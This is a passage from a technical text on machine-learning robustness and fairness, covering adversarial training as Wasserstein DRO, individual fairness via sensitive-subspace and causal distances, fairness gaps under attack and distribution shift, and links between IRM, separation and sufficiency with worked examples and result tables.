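Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|u\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x + u, y)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the change to the input and $\varepsilon$ limits its size, for instance by capping the change to any pixel. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a standard type of unit. Developers therefore approximate the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the step exceeds the limit, brings the input back within it. A model that withstands PGD may still fail against a better attack.

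Adversarial training is also a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set uses a Wasserstein distance, as the two-level set did within groups. Written out, this is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another:

$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z')\sim M}\,[c(z, z')]$$

$M$ ranges over all plans for moving $P$ onto $Q$, and $c(z, z')$ is the cost of moving an example from $z$ to $z'$. If changing a label has infinite cost, the labels stay fixed.

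One variant, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, limits how far each example can move instead of the average distance moved. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) both show that the worst-case risk over a ball in this distance equals the adversarial training objective. The limit applies to each example separately, so the adversary does best by moving each one to the worst point within that limit.

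A limit on the average movement gives the adversary more freedom than the same limit on each person. Suppose a model classifies ten people correctly. Four of them are 0.05, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 from the boundary between yes and no, and the other six are at least 1 away. If nobody may move more than 0.1, the adversary can push only the first person across, and the error rate is 10%. If the average may be 0.1, the adversary has a total movement of 1 to divide among the ten, which is just enough to push four people across, and the error rate is 40%.

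For the average-cost ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case risk has a dual formula:

$$\inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z_0 \sim P}\Big[\sup_z \big(\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big)\Big] \Big\}$$

Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$, the penalty on movement, instead of the radius. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient steps find quickly. A large $\gamma$ keeps the changes small, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate attacks. Training took five to ten times as long as with ERM.

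### Similar people, similar treatment

In 2011 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair model should treat similar people similarly, a standard called individual fairness. For a model $h$ and any two people $x_1$ and $x_2$, it requires

$$d_y\big(h(x_1), h(x_2)\big) \le L\, d_x(x_1, x_2)$$

where $d_y$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, $d_x$ measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the task, and $L$ is a constant. The classifier that approves only black men and white women fails this test under any $d_x$ that ignores sex and race, and nobody has to list subgroups to discover it. The difficulty lies in choosing $d_x$, since few tasks have an agreed measure of who is similar to whom.

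Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this into a DRO problem. They start from the correspondence study, in which an investigator sends employers CVs that differ only in whether the name is more common among white or African-American people. Given a list of sensitive directions, such as the direction from one name to another, their distance removes those directions from the difference between two inputs and measures what is left, so swapping names adds no distance. A Wasserstein ball built on this distance contains every population that an auditor could create by swapping names and making small changes of other kinds. Training minimises the worst-case loss over the ball.

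Suppose a screening model gives each CV the score $s + bn$, where $s$ measures experience and $n$ runs from −1 to 1 according to how common the name is among white applicants. With $b = 0.8$, a qualified applicant with $s = 0.5$ and $n = 1$ scores 1.3, which gives a logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, of 0.24. Changing the name to $n = -1$ lowers the score to −0.3 and raises the loss to 0.85. This swap moves the CV by 2 under ordinary distance, which may exceed the adversary's budget, but by 0 under the fair distance, so the adversary can always make it.

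For an unqualified applicant, the adversary picks the name that raises the score. Either way, a weight of $b$ on the name reduces the model's margin by $|b|$ on every CV, so the best choice is $b = 0$, even if names predicted the label in the training data.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and alter each one to raise its loss, minus the price $\lambda$ times the squared fair distance moved.
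2. Raise $\lambda$ if the average squared distance exceeded the budget, and lower it otherwise.
3. Update the model on the altered examples with their original labels.

The last step makes the standard differ from Dwork's. A model that rejects everyone meets Dwork's standard because it treats similar people identically, but it does badly under this one because it has a high loss on qualified applicants. The drawback is that the method, like separation, relies on the recorded labels being correct.

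Yurochkin and colleagues tested the method on a network that rates words as positive or negative. People's names should not affect the rating, but the network rated names typical of white Americans higher than names typical of African Americans. The table gives differences in average score. The last column compares "Let's go get Italian food" with the same sentence about Mexican food.

| | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
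|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Wasserstein DRO, ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Fair distance from a list of baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fair distance from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of distance. As the last row shows, directions fitted to the names used in the test narrowed the race gap further but carried over less well to food.

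On the Adult data, the researchers made two copies of each person, one listed as a husband and the other as a wife. Ordinary training gave both copies the same prediction 84.8% of the time. The new method raised this to 93.4% but lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) from 82.9% to 78.9%. A network trained to hide sex and race narrowed the gaps between groups but gave both copies the same prediction only 80.7% of the time, so improving group fairness can make individual fairness worse.

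The method's guarantee holds only if some available model is both fair in this sense and accurate. The bound also includes a term for errors in the distance, and more examples reduce that term only if they also improve the distance. The model can still use a proxy, such as a postcode, that was left off the list of sensitive directions.

### Changing more than the name

A name swap leaves the rest of the CV as it was, although sex or race may have influenced that too. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models and Individual Fairness*, build the distance from a causal model instead. In their example $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and education $E$ and income $I$ follow

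$$E = G + U_E, \qquad I = G + 2E + U_I$$

where $U_E$ and $U_I$ stand for a person's own talents. A man with $E = 1$ and $I = 1$ must have $U_E = 0$ and $U_I = -2$. Keeping those talents and setting $G = 0$ gives a woman with $E = 0$ and $I = -2$. She is his counterfactual twin, and the distance between them is zero, although a direct comparison of education and income would put them 4 apart.

For linear models and several common losses, Ehyaei and colleagues proved that the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\delta$ is

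$$R_{\text{twin}}(\theta) + \delta\, L_h\, \|w\|_*$$

$R_{\text{twin}}$ is the average loss when the adversary replaces each person with the twin that gives the model the highest loss. $L_h$ is the steepness of the loss, and $\|w\|_*$ measures how strongly the prediction depends on the underlying talents. Training therefore doesn't require searching for the worst distribution.

In the example, a linear score treats twins alike only if the total effect of $G$ on it is zero. The score $E - G$ meets this condition by subtracting men's advantage, but it uses sex as an input, which US lending law forbids. Without sex as an input, only multiples of $3E - I$ meet the condition, and these count either income or education against the applicant.

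The theory requires each variable to be a function of its causes plus independent noise, with no hidden common causes and no loops. It also requires a view of what changing someone's sex or race means. The equations assume that a person's sex could have been different while their talents stayed the same. For race, someone has to decide whether parents' wealth is an effect of race, in which case it differs for the twin, or part of the background that twins share. The data contain only one version of each person, so no dataset can check a twin directly, and much of what people dispute in a discrimination case has to be assumed.

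Ehyaei and colleagues fitted linear equations to the Adult and COMPAS data and counted the people for whom a comparable person would get a different prediction. Their method had the lowest count of the four they compared, but was slightly less accurate than ERM. The count relies on the same fitted equations, so it would not reveal a mistake in them.

### Protection that some groups lack

The adversarial training objective is an average over examples, so, as with ERM, it can be low even when one group is badly protected. *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021) demonstrates this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten equally large classes. After adversarial training, a standard network correctly classified 93% of unaltered cars and 67% of cars under attack, compared with 65% and 17% for cats. Networks with ordinary training showed no such disparity on unaltered images. *On the Tradeoff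 Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that training against larger changes widens the gap in accuracy under attack.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 22 published robust models. For each class, they computed an average lower bound on the change to an input needed to alter a prediction. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. Models with higher average robustness tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This may be partly arithmetic, since the gap is an absolute difference and a model with no robustness has a gap of zero. A model can have a larger gap than another and still protect every class better.

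Similar gaps appear between groups of people. In an example from *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), a small change to a photograph of a Black woman altered the prediction, while a change of the same size to a photograph of a white man did not. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) found that commercial face recognition systems were far more biased against minority groups on adversarial inputs.

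*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) traces the conflict between fairness and robustness to people's distance from the decision boundary. If a model is 90% accurate on groups A and B, but an attacker can push 5% of group A and 25% of group B from a correct prediction to a wrong one, accuracy under attack is 85% in A and 65% in B. An audit of unaltered inputs would miss this difference. Enforcing fairness can move the boundary closer to people, and the paper reports the resulting loss of robustness across several vision tasks and fairness methods.

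A developer can combine the two adversaries and minimise the worst group's risk under attack:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+u, y)\Big]$$

Shah and colleagues list several training methods along these lines, most of which protect classes rather than demographic groups.

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on a spurious correlation. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows this for a simplified version, which trains one classifier, alters the data against it and trains a second classifier on the result. For illustration, suppose the genuine feature averages 0.5 in the direction of the correct label and the spurious one averages 0.9. An attack that shifts each by 0.5 in the opposite direction leaves 0 and 0.4, so only the spurious feature is still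 useful. If the averages are 1 and 0.4 instead, the attack leaves 0.5 and −0.1, so the genuine feature is more useful. Wang and colleagues likewise find that the attack helps when the spurious correlation is moderate or the genuine feature is easy to learn. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

### Robustness within a fairness budget

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) train a model to minimise the loss under attack, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. With $\tau = 0.015$, the averages may differ by up to about 12 percentage points.

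The experiments used 45,222 records from the Adult data, with three random splits and five values of $\tau$. The models were a logistic regression and a small neural network. Sex was not an input to the models. The attack changed six numerical features, such as age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows the network's results at $\tau = 0.015$, in per cent or percentage points. A positive gap means a higher rate for men.

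| | ERM | Adversarial training | With fairness budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, unaltered | 78.3 | 77.5 | 74.3 |
| Balanced accuracy, attacked | 62.8 | 74.2 | 71.1 |
| Gap in positive predictions, unaltered | 18.6 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| Gap in positive predictions, attacked | 24.2 | 18.9 | 9.6 |
| Gap in true positive rates, attacked | 6.4 | 9.9 | −9.8 |

Adversarial training alone stopped the attack from widening the gap in positive predictions but barely changed the original gap. The budget roughly halved the original gap and kept most of the gain in accuracy under attack.

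The budget also reversed the gap in true positive rates. On unaltered data, men's rate fell by 11.2 points and women's rose by 6.2, turning men's 8.7-point lead into an equal lead for women. Some conflict was to be expected, because independence and separation are incompatible when base rates differ. Nearly four fifths of the reduction in the gap in positive predictions came from levelling down, that is, giving men fewer positive predictions. At the tightest budget, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 59.0% under attack, compared with 64.1% with ERM.

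Rivas and Frank acknowledge several limits. The true positive gaps varied by about five points between the three runs, so they cannot locate the budget at which the reversal occurs. The training attack could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the test attack's limit. The test attack was a single run of PGD, so it does not show how the models would perform under stronger attacks. The budget constrains average probabilities but does not formally bound the gap in yes-or-no decisions. They also did not test a fairness constraint with ordinary training, so the trade-off may not depend on adversarial training.

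### When the two kinds of attack agree

An attacker may also aim at fairness directly. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, attacked a network that predicts gender from CelebA photographs, and a small change to the images raised the gap in true positive rates between young and old people from 3 to 86 percentage points. To widen a gap in average predictions, the attacker raises scores in the group that already has the higher average and lowers them in the other. An attack on accuracy pushes each score away from the true label. The two agree in half of the cases:

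| | Attack on fairness | Attack on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group, positive label | raises score | lowers score |
| Advantaged group, negative label | raises score | raises score |
| Disadvantaged group, positive label | lowers score | lowers score |
| Disadvantaged group, negative label | lowers score | raises score |

Where the attacks agree, defending against one defends against the other. For the remaining people, Chai and Wang compare each person $x$ with a counterpart $x'$ who has the same label but belongs to the other group. For correctly classified people with a positive label in the advantaged group, they proved that

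$$F(x) \le \xi(x') + \alpha\sqrt{n}\,K \sum_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t, x'_t)$$

$F(x)$ is the change in $x$'s score under the attack on accuracy, and $\xi(x')$ is the change in the counterpart's score under the attack on fairness. The attack takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ on $n$ features, and $d(x_t, x'_t)$ is the distance between the two altered inputs at step $t$. Robust accuracy gives a similar bound on robust fairness.

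The result assumes that the model's gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance moved, which is false for ReLU networks because their gradients jump. The bound is also weak unless each person has a close counterpart in the other group, and its factor of $\sqrt{n}$ is 100 for an image with 10,000 pixel values. Lowering this upper limit on the damage doesn't guarantee that the damage falls.

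The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and CelebA, adversarial training for accuracy made gaps between groups grow more slowly under an attack on fairness, and adding a fairness method slowed the growth further. On Adult, training against the attack on fairness also made a network's accuracy more robust. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports the same benefit in both directions.

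These findings concern how much a gap grows under attack, and a gap that barely grows can still be large. In Rivas and Frank's network, adversarial training cut the growth under attack of the gap in positive predictions from 5.6 points to 0.6, but the gap on unaltered data stayed above 18 points.

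## When fairness and robustness require the same thing

Robustness to altered inputs overlaps only partly with fairness. Robustness to changed conditions overlaps with it more, because several requirements in the two fields use the same equation. The groups in these equations are hospitals or forums in robustness research, and women and men in fairness research.

### One statistic, two names

Creager and colleagues compared methods from the two fields by the statistic that each method equalises or minimises. Their main pairs, with one addition, are:

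| Requirement | Robustness, across environments | Fairness, across demographic groups |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss is equal everywhere | REx | Equal group risks |
| The highest risk is as low as possible | Group DRO | Minimax group fairness |
| Given the representation, the true label is equally frequent everywhere | IRM | Sufficiency |
| Given the true label, predictions have the same distribution everywhere | Conditional domain alignment | Separation |

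Creager and colleagues left the fairness entry beside group DRO empty, so the addition here is minimax group fairness. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) makes the link by listing the minimax fairness papers of Martinez, Diana and their colleagues as work on group DRO. Conditional domain alignment trains a network to produce similar internal features across environments for examples with the same label. Without the condition on the label, alignment corresponds to the fairness criterion of independence, and early work on fair representations borrowed its techniques from research on this unconditional form.

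Even when fairness and robustness methods optimise the same objective, they are designed for different conditions after training. A fairness method is usually applied to the same groups that appeared in the training data, but a method such as IRM has to work in environments that did not.

### Why IRM's constraint is sufficiency

The link between IRM and sufficiency takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that labels are 0 or 1 and the loss is the squared error. With a fixed representation $\Phi$, the risk of a classifier $w$ in environment $e$ is a sum over the possible feature values $h$:

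$$R_e(w \circ \Phi) = \sum_h P_e(\Phi(X) = h)\; \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - w(h))^2 \mid \Phi(X) = h\big]$$

Each term is smallest when $w(h)$ equals the average label among examples with features $h$, which is $P_e(Y = 1 \mid \Phi(X) = h)$. One classifier can therefore be optimal in every environment only if this probability is the same in every environment where $h$ occurs. Writing $A = a$ for the environment gives

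$$P(Y = 1 \mid \Phi(X) = h, A = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid \Phi(X) = h, A = b)$$

This condition is sufficiency applied to the representation instead of the score. The model's score $S = w(\Phi(X))$ then satisfies sufficiency too. In each group, every feature value with a score of 0.7 has a positive label 70% of the time, so 70% of the people with that score do too.

Sufficiency of the scores guarantees IRM's constraint only if the representation is the score itself. Suppose a lender's features divide each group's applicants into two equal halves, and everyone gets a score of 0.5. In group 1, 40% of the first half and 60% of the second repay, and in group 2 the rates are reversed. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but no single classifier based on the features is optimal in both. IRM's constraint is therefore stricter than sufficiency for scores. IRMv1's penalty, however, is looser than the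 constraint. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example, the penalty was zero for a predictor whose errors cancelled, so a low penalty does not establish sufficiency.

A model can also satisfy the equation in a way that suits fairness but not robustness. If the features reveal which group an example comes from, each feature value occurs in only one group, so there is nothing to compare across groups. A model that identifies each training hospital by the marks its scanner leaves can be well calibrated for all of them and still fail at a new hospital. This matters less with demographic groups, because the model will be used on the same groups it was trained on. Features that reveal the group also explain why ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency for demographic groups but fails on Colored MNIST, where nothing in an image shows which environment it came from.

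### When separation keeps the risk constant

The pairing of separation with a robustness property depends on how the data arise. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study tasks in which the label causes the input. In their example, pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray, and the model has to infer pneumonia from the image. They assume that:

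1. The label $Y$ and the attribute $A$ together produce the input. Among people with the same label and attribute, inputs have the same distribution wherever the model is used.
2. The label and the attribute may be correlated, but neither causes the other. Their association can change from place to place, while the overall share of each label stays the same.
3. The label affects the input only through certain features $X^*$. The model can recover these from the input, and the attribute does not affect them.
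4. The training data contain every combination of label and attribute that the model will meet.

Let $R_{ya}$ be the model's expected loss among people with label $y$ and attribute $a$. The first premise keeps each $R_{ya}$ fixed, so the risk in a new place $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_y P(y) \sum_a P_t(a \mid y)\, R_{ya}$$

Only the weights $P_t(a \mid y)$ can change. Under separation, predictions for people with label $y$ have the same distribution whatever their attribute, so $R_{ya}$ has the same value $R_y$ for both sexes. The weights for each label sum to 1, so $R_t = \sum_y P(y) R_y$. The risk is therefore the same for every association between label and attribute, a property that Makar and D'Amour call risk invariance.

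A four-cell example shows the difference from independence. Of 1,000 patients, half have pneumonia. In training, 80% of the sick patients are women and 80% of the healthy ones are men. In a new hospital, both figures are 20%. The last three columns give the error rates of three hypothetical classifiers.

| | Training | New hospital | Unconstrained | Separation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
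| Sick women | 400 | 100 | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Sick men | 100 | 400 | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Healthy women | 100 | 400 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Healthy men | 400 | 100 | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| All, training | 1,000 | – | 12% | 20% | 34% |
| All, new hospital | – | 1,000 | 33% | 20% | 16% |

The unconstrained classifier uses female sex as a sign of pneumonia, which works until the association reverses. The classifier that satisfies separation is wrong about 20% of patients in both hospitals. The third classifier satisfies independence in training, where it flags half of the women and half of the men. It does this by missing many sick women and raising many false alarms about men, so it treats male sex as a sign of pneumonia. Its error rate therefore changes with the association. It also stops satisfying independence in the new hospital, where it flags 20% of women and 80% of men.

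For yes-or-no decisions scored by error rate, the converse also holds. If the risk is the same for every possible association, then $R_{ya}$ is equal for both sexes within each label, which is equalised odds. For scores, constant risk guarantees only equal average losses, and the underlying distributions may still differ.

Constant risk can still be high, as it is for a classifier that tosses a coin. Makar and D'Amour therefore also show, using the third premise, that the best predictor with constant risk is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X^*]$, the average label given the features that only the disease affects, and that this predictor satisfies separation. Enforcing separation lowers accuracy on the training distribution, but the resulting model can be as accurate as the best model with constant risk. In the table, separation has the lower error rate when the association is below about 57%. If the association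 is certain to stay at 80%, the only reason to accept the extra errors is a moral one.

### The test on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested this with CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality. They left many healthy women out of the training set so that 30% of its patients were sick, women made up 90% of the sick, and men made up 90% of the healthy. They then evaluated the networks on six test sets in which these last two shares ranged from 10% to 95%.

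One network had no fairness penalty. Another had a penalty for separation, which compared the internal features of women and men separately among sick and healthy patients. A third had a penalty for independence, which compared women and men overall. The fourth used a method from robustness research. It gave each patient the weight

$$u(y, a) = \frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y, a)}$$

and then compared women and men overall. The weights make the data resemble a population in which sex and pneumonia are unrelated.

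The network without a penalty did best on data like the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the association weakened. The network trained with the independence penalty relied on sex in the opposite direction, as in the table above. Across the four networks, smaller violations of equalised odds went with more stable risk, but smaller violations of independence did not.

Surprisingly, the robustness method came closer to separation than the penalty designed for it. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples. The average training batch of 64 images had about 19 sick patients, only two of them men, so comparisons between sick men and sick women were very noisy. Weighting avoids splitting the batch, but it has a similar weakness, because each sick man counts 6.6 times and a few images can dominate. Makar and D'Amour suggest checking whether the separation penalty is much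 larger on validation data than in training and, if so, using weights instead.

The experiment tests the methods fairly, but it doesn't test the premises. The researchers created the shift by sampling patients according to sex and diagnosis, so the images within each combination of the two stayed the same. Real hospitals could also differ in their scanners, in how ill their patients are, or in the other lung conditions that this study excluded.

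### When the premises fail

Many models predict an effect from its causes. Makar and D'Amour mention a model that predicts cardiovascular disease from environmental risk factors. A person's sensitive attribute may influence these factors, which affect the disease through blood pressure. The first premise then fails, because a change in the causes also changes the features of people with a given label.

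Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of people with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest develop a disease, and a model flags everyone with high blood pressure. If 40% of each group have high blood pressure, the model flags 80% of the people who develop the disease and 23% of those who don't in both groups, so separation holds. If the share with high blood pressure rises to 80% in one group, the model flags 96% and 64% in that group, so separation fails, and the risk, measured here as the error rate, rises from 22% to 34%. Sufficiency still holds, because 60% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people develop the disease in each group. Makar and D'Amour cite a 2021 result by Veitch and colleagues that, in some tasks of this type, independence is compatible with the best robust predictor.

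The third premise fails when the attribute changes how a disease looks. Heart conditions appear very differently in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. Separation still keeps the risk constant if each combination of age and disease looks the same everywhere, but the result about the best predictor no longer applies. Suppose a model can detect 90% of cases in adults and at most 70% in children, with the same rate of false alarms. Separation then requires levelling down, because the model has to miss adult cases it could have caught.

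A worst-case objective would not ask for this. If an adversary can choose any association between label and attribute, the highest possible risk is

$$\sum_y P(y)\, \max_a R_{ya}$$

Making predictions worse for adults does not change this maximum. Requiring constant risk and minimising the worst-case risk lead to the same model when the third premise holds, but can lead to different models otherwise.

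### Comments about identity

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) tested IRM on real text, the Civil Comments data, with a less clear-cut result. About 28% of the comments about Black people are labelled toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments, so a model may learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

For each of four identities, the researchers built two training environments and a test environment, all the same size. In every environment, half of the comments were toxic and half were about the identity. Predicting toxicity from whether a comment was about the identity would be correct for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The design copies Colored MNIST, with identity in place of colour. The models were logistic regressions on sentence embeddings,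 lists of numbers that represent a comment's meaning.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns compare comments about the identity with other comments in the test data. Each figure in these columns is the average of the gaps in false positive rate and false negative rate, in percentage points.

| | Training, ERM | Training, IRM | Test, ERM | Test, IRM | Gap, ERM | Gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
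| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM improved both accuracy and fairness for three identities. It gained nothing on comments about neurodiversity, where ERM had relied least on the spurious correlation. Even where IRM helped, the results were modest. An accuracy of 58.1% is only eight points above the 50% expected by chance. To estimate how well a model could do without any spurious correlation, Adragna and colleagues trained one on comments that mention no identity, and it reached about 80%. IRM's remaining gaps of 24 to 33 points are also far from equalised odds.

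The reported difference in the rate of toxic predictions between comments about an identity and other comments is also smaller with IRM. For comments about Black people, it fell from 10.3 percentage points with ERM to 2.4. This is poor evidence of fairness, because 10% of comments about the identity in the test data are toxic, compared with 90% of the others, so a perfect classifier would have a difference of 80 points.

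The researchers added an explicit identity marker to the input to test whether IRM's gain came from relying less on identity. On comments about Black people, ERM's test accuracy fell to 38.8%, while IRM's fell only to 56.0%. This supports the explanation, although IRM would have lost no accuracy if it had ignored identity completely.

IRM probably relied on the length of the comment instead. The researchers represented each comment by adding up numerical codes for its words, then repeated the experiment using the average of the codes. The two representations of a comment point in the same direction, but the sum grows with the number of words. IRM scored 62.3% on the test data with sums, but 50.0% on both the training and test data with averages, which suggests that it had found no other stable feature. This evidence is indirect, because nobody tested whether changing a comment's length changed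 the prediction.

If the explanation is right, IRM met its objective. Comment length had a similar relationship with toxicity in both training environments, which came from the same collection of comments. But length does not make a comment toxic, and Adragna and colleagues expect it to be less useful on Twitter, which restricts length. Censoring people by the length of their comments may treat identities more equally, but few would consider length a fair reason to censor someone.

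The reported gains are also biased upward. The researchers tried 50 random settings for each method and picked the best partly by accuracy on the test environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done for IRM on Colored MNIST.

### Fairness that fades after training

*How Robust is Your Fairness?* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that are fair on their training data stay fair when conditions change, as they would if fairness and robustness were a single problem. The networks were trained on the Adult census data from the 1990s and tested on census data from 2015. Two established fairness methods, LAFTR and adversarial debiasing, train the network against a second model that is trained to predict a person's sex. The table shows the sum of the gaps between men and women in false positive and false negative rates, in percentage points.

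| | Adult test data | 2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.45 | 14.65 |
| LAFTR | 11.96 | 14.80 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.92 | 12.35 |
| Curvature matching | 4.77 | 8.20 |

On the original data, adversarial debiasing removed more than 60% of the gap that ordinary training left. On data from two decades later, it removed about 16%, and LAFTR removed none.

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual methods equalise the groups' losses but not how sharply those losses rise under a small shift. In their experiments, the loss was often much more sharply curved for the minority group, so a small shift hurt that group more. Their own method, curvature matching, adds a penalty on the difference in curvature between the groups. It kept more of its advantage than the other methods did, but its gap still grew by more than 70%.

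Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculated how much fairness a model can lose when the size of the shift has a known limit. Suppose a model approves a share $\beta_a$ of group $a$ in training, and let $\omega_a(x)$ be the factor by which people with features $x$ become more common in that group. For two groups, the new gap in approval rates satisfies

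$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + \sum_a \sqrt{\beta_a (1 - \beta_a)\, \text{Var}(\omega_a)}$$

The group's new approval rate is the average of $\omega_a$ times the decision. It differs from the original rate, $\beta_a$, by the covariance between $\omega_a$ and the decision, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. $\text{Var}(\omega_a)$ is also the $\chi^2$ divergence that sets the size of the ball in DRO, so the same adversary that can raise a model's risk can widen its fairness gap. If a model approves half of each group and $\text{Var}(\omega_a)$ is 0.04 in both, a gap of zero can grow to at most 20 percentage points. If it approves a tenth of each group, the limit is 12 points.

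The result is different if only the groups' base rates change and people with a given label keep the same distribution of features. Error rates within each label then stay the same, so a model that satisfies separation continues to satisfy it. This matches Makar and D'Amour's argument. Approval rates can still drift apart:

$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + \sum_a B_a\, \big|\text{TPR}_a - \text{FPR}_a\big|$$

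where $B_a$ is the largest change in the base rate of group $a$. The hypothetical lender from the start has a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and an 18-point gap in approval rates. If the share who would repay rises from 50% to 60% in group 1 and falls from 20% to 10% in group 2, the gap grows to 30 points, exactly the limit. A more accurate lender would have a greater difference between its two rates and could see its gap grow by more.

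Chen and colleagues tested these limits on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018, using classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Between states, people's features changed much more than the income label did. Within a state over time, the label changed more. For changes over time, the limit on approval gaps was higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the limit was useful only for some decision thresholds. The assumptions held only approximately in both cases, and a developer still has to guess the size of the shift in advance.

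The theory may also explain why equalised odds held less well in 2015 than in the 1990s. Education, age and hours worked are plausibly causes of income rather than effects of it. If so, the premise that preserves separation fails for the Adult data, as it did in the blood pressure example.

### Invariance and multicalibration together

Li and Zhang tried to obtain stable accuracy and fairness from one training objective. Their method, FAIRM, looks for a representation $\Phi$ that meets two conditions for every classifier $u$ in a chosen family, such as all linear ones. The averages

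$$\mathbb{E}_e[\,u(\Phi(X))\,Y\,] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_e[\,u(\Phi(X))^2\,]$$

must be the same in every training environment. FAIRM discards representations that fail and, among the rest, chooses the predictor with the lowest average squared error. The reason for these conditions becomes clear from expanding the risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - u(\Phi(X)))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_e[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_e[u(\Phi(X))\,Y] + \mathbb{E}_e[u(\Phi(X))^2]$$

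The last two terms are now equal across environments, and the first does not depend on the classifier. The same classifier is therefore the best in its family in every environment, as IRM requires. If $\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]$ is also equal across environments, so are the risks, as REx requires.

Li and Zhang proved that FAIRM has the lowest worst-case risk over a broad class of problems, including in unsampled environments. If the family of classifiers is rich enough, FAIRM's scores are also calibrated in every environment, which is multicalibration with environments as the groups. Unlike the usual corrections for multicalibration, FAIRM does not need group membership as an input.

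Both guarantees depend on the training environments being diverse enough to expose any representation that would violate the requirements in an unseen environment. More varied training data make this more likely, but no test on the training data can confirm it.

The conditions can also be too strict. In the three-variable example, FAIRM would reject even the cause $X_1$, as Norman and Meir's method does, and always predict 0.

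In simulations with 400 features, FAIRM's largest error across environments approached that of a method given a list of features to avoid, as the number of training environments rose from 4 to 12. The results on images were less impressive. Li and Zhang put frames around handwritten digits so that the frame's shade helped to predict the digit in training. When the test data mostly reversed this link, FAIRM misclassified 1.48% of ones and sevens, compared with 1.53% for ERM. With zeros and sixes, for which the training environments had opposite correlations, FAIRM's error rate was 0.98% and ERM's was 1.19%. None of these experiments used data about people, so only the theorems support the method's value for fairness.

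### Bias that is the same everywhere

Invariance methods can detect only what varies between environments. Creager and colleagues warn that low error on new distributions is not enough for fairness, because the choice of what to predict or the way people collected the data may itself be unfair. They cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, although less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Similarly, Adragna and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' toxicity labels are biased against some demographic groups.

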